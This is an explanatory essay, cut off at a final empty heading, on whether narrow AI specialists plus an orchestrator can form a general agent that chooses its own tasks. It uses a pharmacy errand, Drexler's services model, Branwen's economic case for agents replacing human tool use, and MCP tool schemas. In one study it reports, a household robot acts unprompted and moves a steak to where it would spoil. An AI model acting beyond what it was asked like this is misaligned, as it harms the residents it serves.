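# Combining many narrow AI systems into one agent that chooses its own tasks

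## What it means to combine many systems into one agent

Engineers have mostly built artificial intelligence one task at a time. One system drives a car, another turns speech into text, another estimates depth from a photograph, and none can perform the others' tasks. An agent that combines such systems would use each as a component and decide which to use at a given moment. In the most demanding version, it would also choose its own tasks. Researchers have long studied part of this problem as action selection, which means deciding what to do next. They usually assume a list of possible actions that the designer fixed beforehand.

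### The medicine errand

An agent that looks after a house might have a robot body, a phone line and the use of a self-driving car. It might notice, without being told, that a box of blood-pressure tablets is nearly empty. It could then phone the pharmacy to order more, drive there, recognise the right bag among those on the counter, carry it home and put it in the bathroom cabinet.

The errand needs at least five kinds of system:

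| System | What goes in | What comes out | Where the errand needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Speech on a phone line | Speech, and a record of what the pharmacist agreed to | Ordering the tablets |
| Driving | Camera and other sensor data, a map, a destination | Steering, braking, acceleration | The trip there and back |
| Perception | Images | Names and positions of objects, text on labels | Counting tablets, finding the bag |
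| Planning | A goal and a description of the situation | An ordered set of steps | Phoning before driving, arriving before closing time |
| Manipulation | Images, joint positions, an instruction | Movements of arm and fingers | Lifting the bag, opening the cabinet |

The boundaries between systems are partly a matter of convenience, since a driving system has its own perception and a manipulation system may too. But no system obviously handles the step from a fact to a goal. Perception can supply the fact that four tablets are left, and a planner can work out how to get more once that is the goal, but neither determines that somebody should get more.

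### Systems, models and agents

A *narrow system* is an AI system built or trained for one kind of task. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes narrow AI as "specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". What counts as one task is loosely defined, since driving to the pharmacy includes merging, reading signs and giving way to an ambulance. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) refers instead to goals in a narrow domain, which suits driving better. A system that drives a car can be excellent and still be narrow, because its driving skill wouldn't let it order tablets from the pharmacy.

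A narrow system is called a *specialist* when it serves as a component that an agent can call on. For example, driving software is a specialist when the household agent summons the car, but only a narrow system when a passenger does.

A *general model*, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, is a large model trained on broad data that handles many kinds of task without retraining. In the errand, it could read the pharmacy's opening hours, work out that the phone call has to come first and draft what to say, but it could not do any of this alone. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that a bare language model keeps no memory between calls and has no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a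 system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next. Definitions vary in how much more they require. Hugging Face traces the word to reinforcement learning (training by reward), where an agent is just a function from observations to actions, a definition that even a thermostat meets. The Singapore glossary requires plans, several steps with uncertain outcomes, and little or no human oversight, which includes the household agent but excludes the thermostat. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the intergovernmental economic body OECD, uses a separate term, "agentic AI", for several coordinated agents. The household agent could also fit that term if its dialogue system were itself an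 agent. This would make little difference to the rest of the household agent, which would still send the dialogue system an instruction and receive a result.

The *orchestrator* is the part of an agent that decides which specialist or tool to use, what instructions to give it, and when to stop. When the phone call ends, the orchestrator starts the driving system and supplies the pharmacy's address. A general model often fills this role, but hand-written rules can too. Hugging Face notes that some software frameworks use the word only for a controller that manages several whole agents. That sense is too narrow for the errand, because most of the components are not agents. Not every robot has an orchestrator. In the subsumption architecture that Rodney Brooks developed for mobile robots in the 1980s, small modules run side by side in layers, upper layers can suppress the inputs or outputs of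 lower ones, and no single part picks the next action.

A *tool call* is a structured request by which a model gets other software, or another model, to do something. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) includes a planner prompt for a home robot that lists the permitted actions, including speaking, searching the web, switching lights and navigating. The model has to return exactly one next action with its parameters, plus a note of what is visible, what it has already done and why this action comes next. For the errand, the request might name the navigation action, the pharmacy as its target and "none" as the item to carry, or the bag on the way home.

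A tool also comes with a description, which can include conditions for its use. In the prompts that *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) uses for a simulated home robot, picking up an object is valid only if the robot is close to it and holding nothing else, and the object is not inside a closed receptacle. So before the robot can take the old tablet box out of the cabinet, the door must be open and the new bag must be out of its hand. The orchestrator has to follow these conditions or learn about them from failed actions.

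A *policy* is a function, usually learned, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. One policy might close the robot's fingers around the paper bag, adjusting as the paper crumples. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. People who work on language models also use "policy" for the behaviour of a whole agent, so the word can be ambiguous. A grasping policy contains no information about whether the tablets are running out, so it could grasp the bag perfectly during an errand that made no sense.

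The last term, *harness*, means the software around a model that supplies its observations and turns its outputs into actions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, gives it four jobs. It stands between the model's output and any outside action, keeps state from one model call to the next, restricts which actions may go ahead, and stores memory and observations outside the model so that the agent can recover after an interruption. In the errand, the harness gives the model the latest camera image, passes the navigation request to the car and blocks a payment above some limit. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment (here the streets, the shop and the house) and from the platform (the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent). The analysis covers text-based agents for software and office work and excludes robots, though Liu expects several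 of its lessons to apply to them. Other writers call much the same thing scaffolding. Hugging Face distinguishes the two terms, using scaffolding for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and harness for the code that calls the model, handles its requests and determines when to stop.

### The agent loop

These pieces form an agent because they run in a cycle. Suppose the robot is standing at the pharmacy counter with two paper bags in front of it.

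1. The harness assembles the model's input: the task, the rules, the available tools, the record of the errand so far and a fresh camera image. If the record has grown too long, the harness shortens or summarises it.
2. The model, acting as orchestrator, returns a tool call. It requests that the perception system read the label on the left-hand bag.
3. The harness checks the request against its permissions. Reading a label is harmless. Paying might need a person's approval.
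4. The perception system runs and returns a surname, which is the wrong one.
5. The harness adds that result to the record.
6. The cycle starts again with the longer record, and this time the model requests the label on the right-hand bag.

The loop ends when the model returns a plain answer with no tool call, or when it reaches a limit set by the developer, such as a maximum number of rounds. At step $t$, the orchestrator computes the action $a_t$ from the record $h_t$. Adding the action and its result, $o_{t+1}$, gives the new record $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. The agent can only take into account what is in that record, so it can't respond to a wrong surname on a label if the surname never reaches the record.

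A log in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) shows the same pattern on a physical robot. A user requests a bottle of water. The robot drives to the pantry, where no single bottle fits the request, so the agent asks the user, who picks orange juice. After the robot grasps the drink, the harness runs a separate evaluator to check that the grasp succeeded, and the robot heads to the desk only once the check passes. The check gives the agent "ground truth" from its environment, which Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* says agents need at each step, because a model's expectation that an action worked is not evidence that it did.

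Nothing in the loop is about robots or where the task comes from; the task is already given in step 1.

### Connecting, selecting and choosing

People often run together three abilities that the errand requires.

*Connecting* systems means making the output of one usable by another. The dialogue system has to output an address in a form the driving system accepts, and the order number from the phone call has to be available when the robot reads labels at the counter. *Selecting* means deciding which system to run at each point in a task, what instruction to give it, and whether the task is finished. *Task choice* means deciding which tasks to work on.

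A little notation shows why these come apart. Let $g$ be the task. Selecting is a function that takes $g$ and the record $h$ and returns a specialist with an instruction, or "stop". Task choice takes the record and some broad, lasting instruction $m$, and returns $g$. The task is an input to selecting and an output of task choice. A person could type in every $g$ for years, and an agent with superb selection would never once have to produce one. Connecting appears in neither function; it fixes which specialists there are to select from. (Whether a long enough list of connected specialists ever amounts to general ability is a separate dispute.)

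Selection and task choice are easy to confuse because one general model may do both in the same loop. It is also hard to separate means from ends. Suppose the pharmacy has run out of the tablets and the agent, without being told to, tries another across town. It seems more natural to say that it found another way to do the task it had than that it chose a new one. Yet fetching tablets is itself only a way of keeping somebody healthy, so by the same reasoning only an ultimate purpose would ever count as a chosen task.

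A workable test of whether an agent chooses its own tasks is whether it sets the success condition. The instruction "Refill the prescription" already implies one, which is that new tablets are in the house. An agent that tries a second pharmacy is choosing a different way to meet that condition, not a new task. "Look after this household" gives no condition that anyone could check this afternoon, so the agent has to write one, such as "tablets in the cabinet before Thursday", and put it ahead of the laundry. Task choice is a matter of degree because instructions can be more or less vague.

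Two recent robotics papers differ in whether the robot chooses its own tasks. In one of the household tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the request describes who is going out and why, and the robot has to prepare that person's bag and tidy up. It must search a memory of the household to find that Emma takes her wallet and power bank when she works away from home, and look around the room to see which things still need packing. The robot has to infer a lot, but the request, the memory and the rules of the task already determine what counts as finished. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a household robot sometimes acts without a request, and a language model plays the resident, who may accept the action, undo it or skip a step that it has made unnecessary. In one example, the robot moves a raw steak to a cabinet, where it will spoil, and the resident has to put it back.

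### Four hard cases

A phone with many apps can do many different things, such as call the pharmacy, show the route, read a label through its camera and pay. Some of the apps are also connected, so tapping an address in a message opens the map. But the owner still decides which errand to run and which apps to use for it, and adding more apps would not change that.

A fixed pipeline is harder to classify because it connects all its parts and runs without anyone asking, but doesn't choose its tasks. For example, a scale could sit under the tablet box, and when the weight falls below a threshold, a program would call the pharmacy, place the order and send the car. The developer wrote the trigger, the steps and the success condition months ago, and if the pharmacist offers a different brand, the program has no branch for the reply. Acting unprompted is therefore not enough to show that a machine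 chose its task. Anthropic calls such arrangements workflows, in which models and tools run along predefined code paths, and contrasts them with agents, in which the model directs its own process. A pipeline can include some selection, such as a classifier that sends refund requests down one path and technical questions down another, but it selects from a short list of predefined options. Many real products combine a fixed outer sequence with a freer agent at certain points inside it.

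A model can also call tools on request. When someone types "refill my prescription", the model works out that it needs the phone, then the car, then the arm. It may select tools very well over many steps. Anthropic describes agents in general as beginning their work with a command from, or a discussion with, a human user. By that description, an agent can be fully functional without ever choosing its own tasks.

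An agent with a *standing mandate*, a broad and lasting instruction such as "run this shop" or "keep this household going", needs all three abilities. But if the mandate comes with a checklist that includes "count the tablets every Monday and reorder below ten", the developer has again chosen the tasks, and the agent is a pipeline with a model inside. A person writes the mandate in any case, so the agent's choices are never wholly its own, but the same is true of most employees, including shop managers, who still make decisions.

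### What would count as success

A machine would close the gap between today's separate systems and the agent in the errand example if it completed the errand without being prompted, in an unfamiliar town, even though something failed along the way.

An agent acts unprompted only if nobody spoke to it that morning and, as the case of the scale under the box shows, no developer wrote a rule about tablets. The agent should also have a mandate for the household and many other things it could be doing.

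Setting the errand in an unfamiliar town makes it harder to tune the agent to the location in advance. An engineer who already knows the shop, the counter and the cabinet can adjust every hand-over between systems until the errand works there and nowhere else. In a new town, the agent does not know the opening hours, the parking or the shape of the bag beforehand.

The testers should plant an unannounced failure, such as a bag for another customer with the same surname or a pharmacy that has moved. The agent has to detect the problem from what its specialists return and change its plan without a person stepping in. If nothing goes wrong during the test, the testers can't tell whether the agent was checking the results.

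Evaluators should judge the agent by the state of the house, not by what it reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked the flight, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. Here the test is whether the right tablets are in the right cabinet before the old ones run out. The same guide recommends testing cases where a behaviour should not occur as well as cases where it should. Some test households should therefore contain a nearly empty box that the agent should leave alone because the doctor has ended the course. An agent that reorders whatever runs low would pass the tests that call for reordering but fail this one.

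There also needs to be a rule about what the agent can ask the residents. It seems fine for the agent to ask whether another brand is acceptable, as a careful human helper would. But if it asks every morning whether anyone needs anything, the residents are choosing its tasks.

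## Whether a collection of narrow systems can be general

The medicine errand needs five kinds of specialist. Engineers could add a sixth, and a sixtieth, and it is natural to ask whether a long enough list would ever give an agent that can do whatever a resident asks of it. The case that it would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every task that people do could be served by some narrow system.
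2. Something can match each task to the right system.
3. That something need not itself be generally intelligent.
4. So engineers can assemble a general agent from narrow parts.

This argument is attractive because engineers would only have to keep building the kind of system they already know how to build, without inventing a general intelligence. "General" here means that a system can do any task it is given, whether or not it can choose its own tasks.

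### Tasks that no specialist covers

Premise 1 is that for every task $t$, there is some possible narrow system $s$ that does it ($\forall t\,\exists s$). An agent needs something stronger, a collection $S$ that already contains a suitable system for every task before the task comes up ($\exists S\,\forall t\,\exists s \in S$). Similarly, a tailor who can make a suit for any customer may not have one in stock for every customer.

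The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. Situations combine pieces in more ways than any programmer could anticipate. A house with 200 movable objects contains 19,900 pairs of objects and about 1.3 million triples. Those counts exaggerate the problem, because one grasping policy can handle many objects, and most combinations, such as a cup next to a book, need nothing new. The difficult combinations are the ones that behave differently from their parts.

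Suppose the pharmacy switches from boxes of tablets to bottles with child-resistant caps, which open only when pushed down and turned at the same time. The robot needs one hand to hold the bottle. For the other hand, it has one policy for pushing and another for turning, but none that does both at once. The orchestrator can call the two policies in any order, but the cap springs back up when the pushing stops, so the turning policy only spins it without opening the bottle.

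Peter Voss, chief executive of Aigo.ai, argues in *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in Towards Data Science, that narrow systems lack what such a moment requires. The requirements he lists include reasoning, memory, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and learning in real time, sometimes from a single example. A narrow system can do without these because its designer did the thinking beforehand. He thinks machine learning doesn't change this much, since a person still selects and labels the data, chooses the architecture and tunes it for the application. For example, whoever trained the turning policy decided which caps to include.

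Voss also claims that the missing features can't be "bolted on", and that narrow systems differ too much in architecture and data format to be combined. Both claims now look too strong. The harness that Liu describes adds memory to a model by storing it outside the model, and narrow systems can exchange requests and results even if their internals have nothing in common.

The point about learning is stronger. After one failed attempt, the orchestrator can use the record to avoid repeating the failure. But a note that "push, then turn" failed doesn't enable the robot's hand to push while turning. A person would probably fumble with the cap for a minute and then know how to open it. The robot's specialists don't learn from the record, which only changes how the robot uses them.

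Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends on how long the agent has. It is false for a collection that nobody may add to, as the single example of the bottle cap shows. If engineers can train a new policy and send it to the robot the following week, the premise is plausible for a great many tasks, since the cap is not an especially hard case. Whether the premise holds under Voss's standard, which requires the system to learn while it is working, is an open question, partly because general models can now write some new controllers themselves.

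### Drexler: generality as the ability to build new services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler accepts that any fixed collection of narrow systems will have gaps. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes a model of advanced AI called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so general AI is a service that provides new services.

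In the notation above, Drexler replaces the fixed collection $S$ with a development process $D$ that takes a task and returns a new specialist, $D(t) = s$. For the bottle cap, one service would ask the resident what she needs. Others would propose a design, train a policy, look for ways to make it fail, test it before release and collect reports of failures afterwards. The system that builds the new policy doesn't have to modify itself, and the new policy doesn't have to be able to learn. Developers can also pool experience from many robots, so the second household to encounter the cap could download the skill.

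Drexler answers Voss directly: even if narrow AI relies on its designer's intelligence, designing is itself a set of tasks that AI can take over. He argues that advances in AI will allow the gradual automation of all human tasks, and since AI research and development consists of human tasks, AI will gradually automate that too. But he introduces the first step as a hypothesis, and it is close to premise 1. His argument therefore shows what would follow if narrow systems could take over every task, including the design of other systems, but it isn't evidence that they could.

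Drexler has a proposal for premise 2 as well. He pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile, and the gaps between tiles are services that nobody has built yet. To use the picture in a working system, neural networks would turn the task and each available service into vectors, $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{s}_i$, which are lists of numbers. The system could then choose the service with the highest cosine similarity,

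$$i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{s}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}_i\rVert},$$

a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. Searching a long list isn't an obstacle. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and the retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products. If a task falls into a gap, a slower process trains a new system for it. Behind that is a still slower and more expensive one, which does AI research.

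The child-resistant cap is a hard case for this scheme because it looks much like an ordinary cap and is described in similar words. The search could easily return the ordinary turning policy with a high score, and the robot would never learn that it lacked a suitable one. Similarity helps only if it predicts success, which Drexler expects of well-trained vectors but doesn't measure. The whole errand is harder still, because it doesn't resemble any single service. Something has to split it into a phone call, a drive, a search and a grasp before any part can be matched to a service.

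### Whether the selector has to be general

Splitting up a new task requires understanding it, and critics of premise 3 can reply that this understanding is most of what people mean by general intelligence. If so, all the generality is in the selector and doesn't come from combining narrow parts.

The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses about how anything can be good at many kinds of problem. The compact hypothesis is that a single method that isn't made of narrower ones works efficiently across real-world problems. The ensemble hypothesis is that no such method exists, or none is efficient, and that general ability comes from combining many narrow optimisers, procedures that are each good at one kind of problem. General intelligence would then be the algorithm that selects narrow optimisers for a problem, generates new ones and combines their results.

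The poster leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region of an adult's visual cortex can leave a person unable to tell faces apart but still able to tell objects apart, and a very rare condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better at distinguishing human faces. So even face recognition seems to be a specialised skill that narrows with experience. But in people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests that an underlying flexible process produces these specialised systems.

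The post also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This is weaker evidence because, as the poster acknowledges, the problems people face are a tiny and highly structured subset of the possible ones. The theorems don't determine how much one method can exploit that structure. The poster describes the whole post as exploratory and says they aren't confident in it.

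If the ensemble hypothesis is right, it supports premise 1 but weakens premise 3. The brain would be a working example of broad ability made from narrow parts, but whatever selects and generates those parts would be the general intelligence. A commenter on the post distinguished minds that can grow new special-purpose processes from minds that have a fixed set and can do little beyond it. The poster replied that a fixed set had never been a candidate for general intelligence, because there are too many possible kinds of problem. The commenter placed humans somewhere between these two kinds of mind.

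One of Drexler's observations could be used to defend premise 3. Running a chemical plant involves chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and he observes that the knowledge needed to manage across these fields overlaps only slightly with the knowledge that each field needs. A manager can send a problem to the chemists without being able to solve it. This is a fair objection to the view that a selector must contain every skill it calls on. In the bottle case, the selector needs the information that the pushing and turning must happen together, but it can leave the finger forces to a policy. However, the plant's managers are people, who already have general intelligence, so human organisations can't show that coordination would work without it.

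His other example, a translation system from 2017, involves no human. A small managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" from a pool of thousands, and the experts came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them subjects. The managing component was not generally intelligent, so the example shows that a narrow selector can work. But its task was easier than that of the household's orchestrator, because it was trained alongside its experts and handled only one kind of work.

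Premise 3 seems right for tasks that recur. A table of rules can send every request for a lift to the driving system. The objection is much stronger for unfamiliar tasks, because the orchestrator needs facts about things like caps, pharmacists and closing times, and nobody can list in advance which facts it will need. Engineers have mostly responded by using a general model as the orchestrator. That may be good engineering, but it gives up premise 3. The conclusion is then that a general agent can be built from narrow parts and one general part, which is much less surprising.

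### One agent or many services

Drexler agrees with the argument that a broad, extensible set of services would amount to general intelligence, but he denies its further claim that the services would have to form one agent. He describes the general capacity to develop services as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". In his account, agents are one kind of product that services can build and clients can use. A resident might have a phone service, a driving service and a robot, and decide for herself when to use each, so she would not need the household agent.

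John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical function, called its utility. Drexler argues that a system made of such agents need not itself behave like one large agent with one goal, as writers on AI safety had often assumed. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C, ranking them ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can represent those preferences. Drexler adds that a system with one bounded job, such as translating a sentence and stopping, can meet the consistency conditions trivially, without any goal that extends into the future.

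In his reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo is sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. Ngo broadly agrees that AI services will be superhuman in many ways before any single superhuman AI exists, but thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one goal-directed agent. He argues that even if the services model describes the first stage of development well, it may fit less well by the time AI becomes truly dangerous.

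Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons to expect such a convergence. It mainly argues against the proposal that AI should remain a tool. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had illustrated that proposal with Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

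Branwen's first argument is economic. People want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for getting there. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If human decisions take up a fraction $h$ of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by at most a factor of $1/h$. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human supervisor can therefore never run more than twice as fast. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

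The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system to learn and compute. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to work on a problem, which examples to train on, what design to use and what to try in the outside world. For example, suppose a robot must find the grip force at which a paper bag starts to tear, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing forces at random takes on the order of a thousand trials, while halving the remaining range with each trial takes about ten. In general, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Branwen's larger example is AlphaGo, which learned to predict the moves in human games of Go and then went from professional to superhuman level by playing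 against itself.

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. He says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Those conditions are hard for a household robot to meet, since it would tear bags as it explored. He also concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

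Branwen's argument counts against Drexler less than the titles suggest. Branwen summarises him as arguing that narrow tool AI will win economically, but Drexler's services include agents that act, such as a system that drives a car to a place the user has chosen. His examples of services also include searching for better network designs and choosing training settings, and each of these can be done within a bounded task that ends. A policy that selects its own training examples doesn't need to make decisions about unrelated tasks. Branwen shows that the freedom to choose is useful at many levels, but not that one agent should make all the choices.

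The economic argument is stronger, and Drexler has a partial answer to it. He thinks people can guide and monitor AI research without slowing it down, by working outside its fastest loop. He also regards human guidance as part of developing products that users want. This answer works well for designing a new policy but less well for running a house, where the resident's attention is scarce. If she has to notice the empty box, call the pharmacy service and then summon the car, she is doing the orchestrator's work.

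Another reply to Branwen is that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, which involves no choice of actions, and that agency adds comparatively little. Language models give this some support, since they learned a great deal from text before anyone trained them to act. But Branwen takes the same history as evidence for his side. He had thought the possibility of a tool containing agent-like planning was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

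Later writing has narrowed the disagreement. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a post in which Drexler says the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated", so he isn't predicting that nobody will build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, repeats the economic argument and adds that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it. This is good evidence of demand, but little evidence about whether one agent does better than several bounded services.

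General models have weakened a different part of Drexler's account. In 2019 he noted that networks for recognising faces, classifying images and playing Go were all distinct, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. One general model now does many jobs that he expected separate networks to do. His definitions still hold, because a service is something a system does, and one model can provide many services. But his view fits one large model as well as a thousand small ones, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to build many small ones.

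An experiment could test what remains of the dispute by giving two similar households the same specialist systems. In one, a resident would call each system when she wants it, while in the other a single agent would coordinate them. The experiment would compare what gets done, what goes wrong and how many minutes the residents spend on it. Branwen's economic argument implies that the second household will outperform the first as the systems improve, because the resident's time becomes a larger share of the total time.

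### Which premises an experiment could settle

Premise 1 can be refuted only if it has a deadline, because otherwise an engineer can always promise a system for the next task. A fair test would have outsiders write a list of household tasks after the developers have frozen their collection. The testers would record how many tasks the agent can do immediately, after a day and after a month, and how many hours of human work each new specialist took. The hours of work matter most for deciding between Voss and Drexler. If they stay high, the intelligence is still coming from the designers. If they fall towards zero while the range of tasks keeps growing, development has become a service.

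Premise 2 can also be tested, provided that testers separate bad matching from missing specialists. They could ask experts to assign each task to a specialist by hand, check that the specialist succeeds, and then count how often the automatic matcher's choice also succeeds. The test should include some tasks with no suitable specialist, such as the child-resistant cap, where the right answer is "none".

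Part of the dispute over premise 3 is about definitions. If general intelligence is defined as good selection, the premise is false whatever experiments show. A more useful question is how much general ability a selector needs. Researchers can test this by keeping the specialists fixed and varying the selector, from a list of rules to a small trained classifier to increasingly strong general models, on tasks written after all the specialists and selectors were finished. If the classifier performs as well as the strongest model, that supports premise 3. If success rises with the selector's scores on unrelated reasoning tests, the critics are right that the generality is in the selector. Existing measurements cover parts of this range of selectors.

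Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also depend on an unstated premise that parts which work separately also work together. The dialogue system may recognize the pharmacist's speech correctly and the car may drive perfectly, but the robot can still arrive at the wrong branch because the dialogue system recorded the shop's name without the street.

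## How separate systems pass information to each other

The car went to the wrong branch because nothing checked that the address it received from the dialogue system included a street. A hand-over between two systems needs a request (order the tablets), its parameters (which tablets, for whom, how many), a result (an order number and an address) and some sign of confidence or failure (the line was bad and the street name is a guess). Developers can easily forget the last of these, because an agent works fine without it until a specialist makes a mistake.

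### A shared workspace

In a blackboard system, a design from the Hearsay-II speech-recognition project in the 1970s, specialists exchange information through one shared memory, the blackboard, instead of directly. Each specialist becomes eligible to run when the contents of the blackboard meet its condition, and a control component decides which eligible specialist runs next. That specialist can then add a partial solution to the blackboard. In the errand, the dialogue system would write down a pickup address, which would make the driving system eligible to run without either system needing any information about the other.

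Cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a mind implemented in software, use a similar memory. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar, one of the best known, in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar's working memory holds the current goal and what the system has perceived, while its knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules. *Score* (2023), a paper about another rule engine, describes Soar's cycle. Perception puts the starting state into working memory. Every rule whose conditions hold then fires, but rules can only add information or suggest an operator, such as "drive to the address". When no more rules can fire, Soar chooses one operator, uses it to change working memory and sends it to an output module, which might control motors. The motor system can also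 report to working memory during a movement, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), so a rule can respond if a hand gets stuck.

A shared memory works only if all the modules use the same vocabulary. If the dialogue system writes "pickup: Green Cross" and the driving rule looks for "destination street", the rule never fires and nothing reports an error. A team that builds a dozen modules itself can agree on every symbol, but this is much harder when the modules come from different companies.

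### From plain text to typed calls

Language models made it possible to skip most of that agreement. *HuggingGPT* (2023) used ordinary language as the interface between a controlling language model and specialist models that other people had published on Hugging Face. The controller split a user's request into sub-tasks, assigned each one to a specialist based on its written description, and combined the results into one answer. This let it use specialists that nobody had designed to work together. But plain text allows imprecise messages, such as one that gives a car the destination "the branch by the old mill, I think."

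Typed tool calls keep the written description but fix the form of everything else. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of its parameters and their types. An optional second schema describes the result. The description below, for a dialogue system that phones pharmacies, follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

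```json
{
  "name": "phone_pharmacy",
  "description": "Phones a pharmacy and orders a repeat prescription. Works only during opening hours. Does not pay.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "phone_number": { "type": "string" },
      "patient": { "type": "string" },
      "medicine": { "type": "string", "description": "Name and strength, as on the box" },
      "boxes": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
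    },
    "required": ["phone_number", "patient", "medicine", "boxes"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "street": { "type": "string", "description": "Street and number of the branch" },
      "town": { "type": "string" },
      "street_confidence": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "street", "town", "street_confidence"]
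  }
}
```

To order the tablets, the model returns the tool's name and a set of arguments, and the harness sends them as a request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "phone_pharmacy",
    "arguments": {
      "phone_number": "555-0142",
      "patient": "Ana Novak",
      "medicine": "amlodipine 5 mg",
      "boxes": 1
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries metadata, such as the protocol version. The result might be order A-318, at 14 Mill Road in Ashby, with a confidence of 0.6 in the street.

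This schema would catch the original mistake, because a result with the shop's name and no street lacks a required field. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the server that runs the tool to return results that match the tool's output schema, and recommends that the software on the model's side check them. Checking against the schema cannot detect a wrong street name, for example if the pharmacist actually said Mill Lane.

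The confidence score is useful here. It was added for this example and isn't one of MCP's standard result fields. Suppose a trip to the wrong street wastes 40 minutes and calling back to confirm takes 2. If the address is right with probability $p$, going straight there wastes $40(1-p)$ minutes on average, so the agent should call back whenever $p$ is below 0.95. At 0.6, it should call. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the addresses with a score of 0.6 are right.

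The Model Context Protocol has standard ways to report outright failures. If a tool phones a pharmacy and nobody answers, it returns a result with an error flag and an explanation, which the model can use to try again with different arguments. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error instead. The protocol's developer guide, *Errors*, describes this as an error that the model never sees, although the specification allows the software to pass it on. If the software doesn't, the orchestrator may have no way to work out why the pharmacy never got a call.

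MCP dates from November 2024, and a year later its maintainers called it the de facto standard in *One Year of MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026 its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads are only a rough guide to use because automated builds can fetch the same package many times. The July version made each request self-contained. If a tool needs to keep something between calls, it returns an identifier, which the model supplies again later. When the robot reads labels at the counter, the identifier could be the order number, A-318. The maintainers claim that this works better than hidden session data because the model can pass a visible identifier from tool to tool, but they give no measurements.

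A specialist reached through a typed call can itself be an agent. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype for mine control rooms in which an orchestrator reads a description and a schema for each specialist agent and calls it like any other tool. The paper also cites a forensic analysis of MCP systems, which found that production logs often don't show which tool ran with which arguments. After a failed errand, an engineer with such logs couldn't tell whether the dialogue system or the orchestrator had dropped the street.

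### What is lost at a boundary

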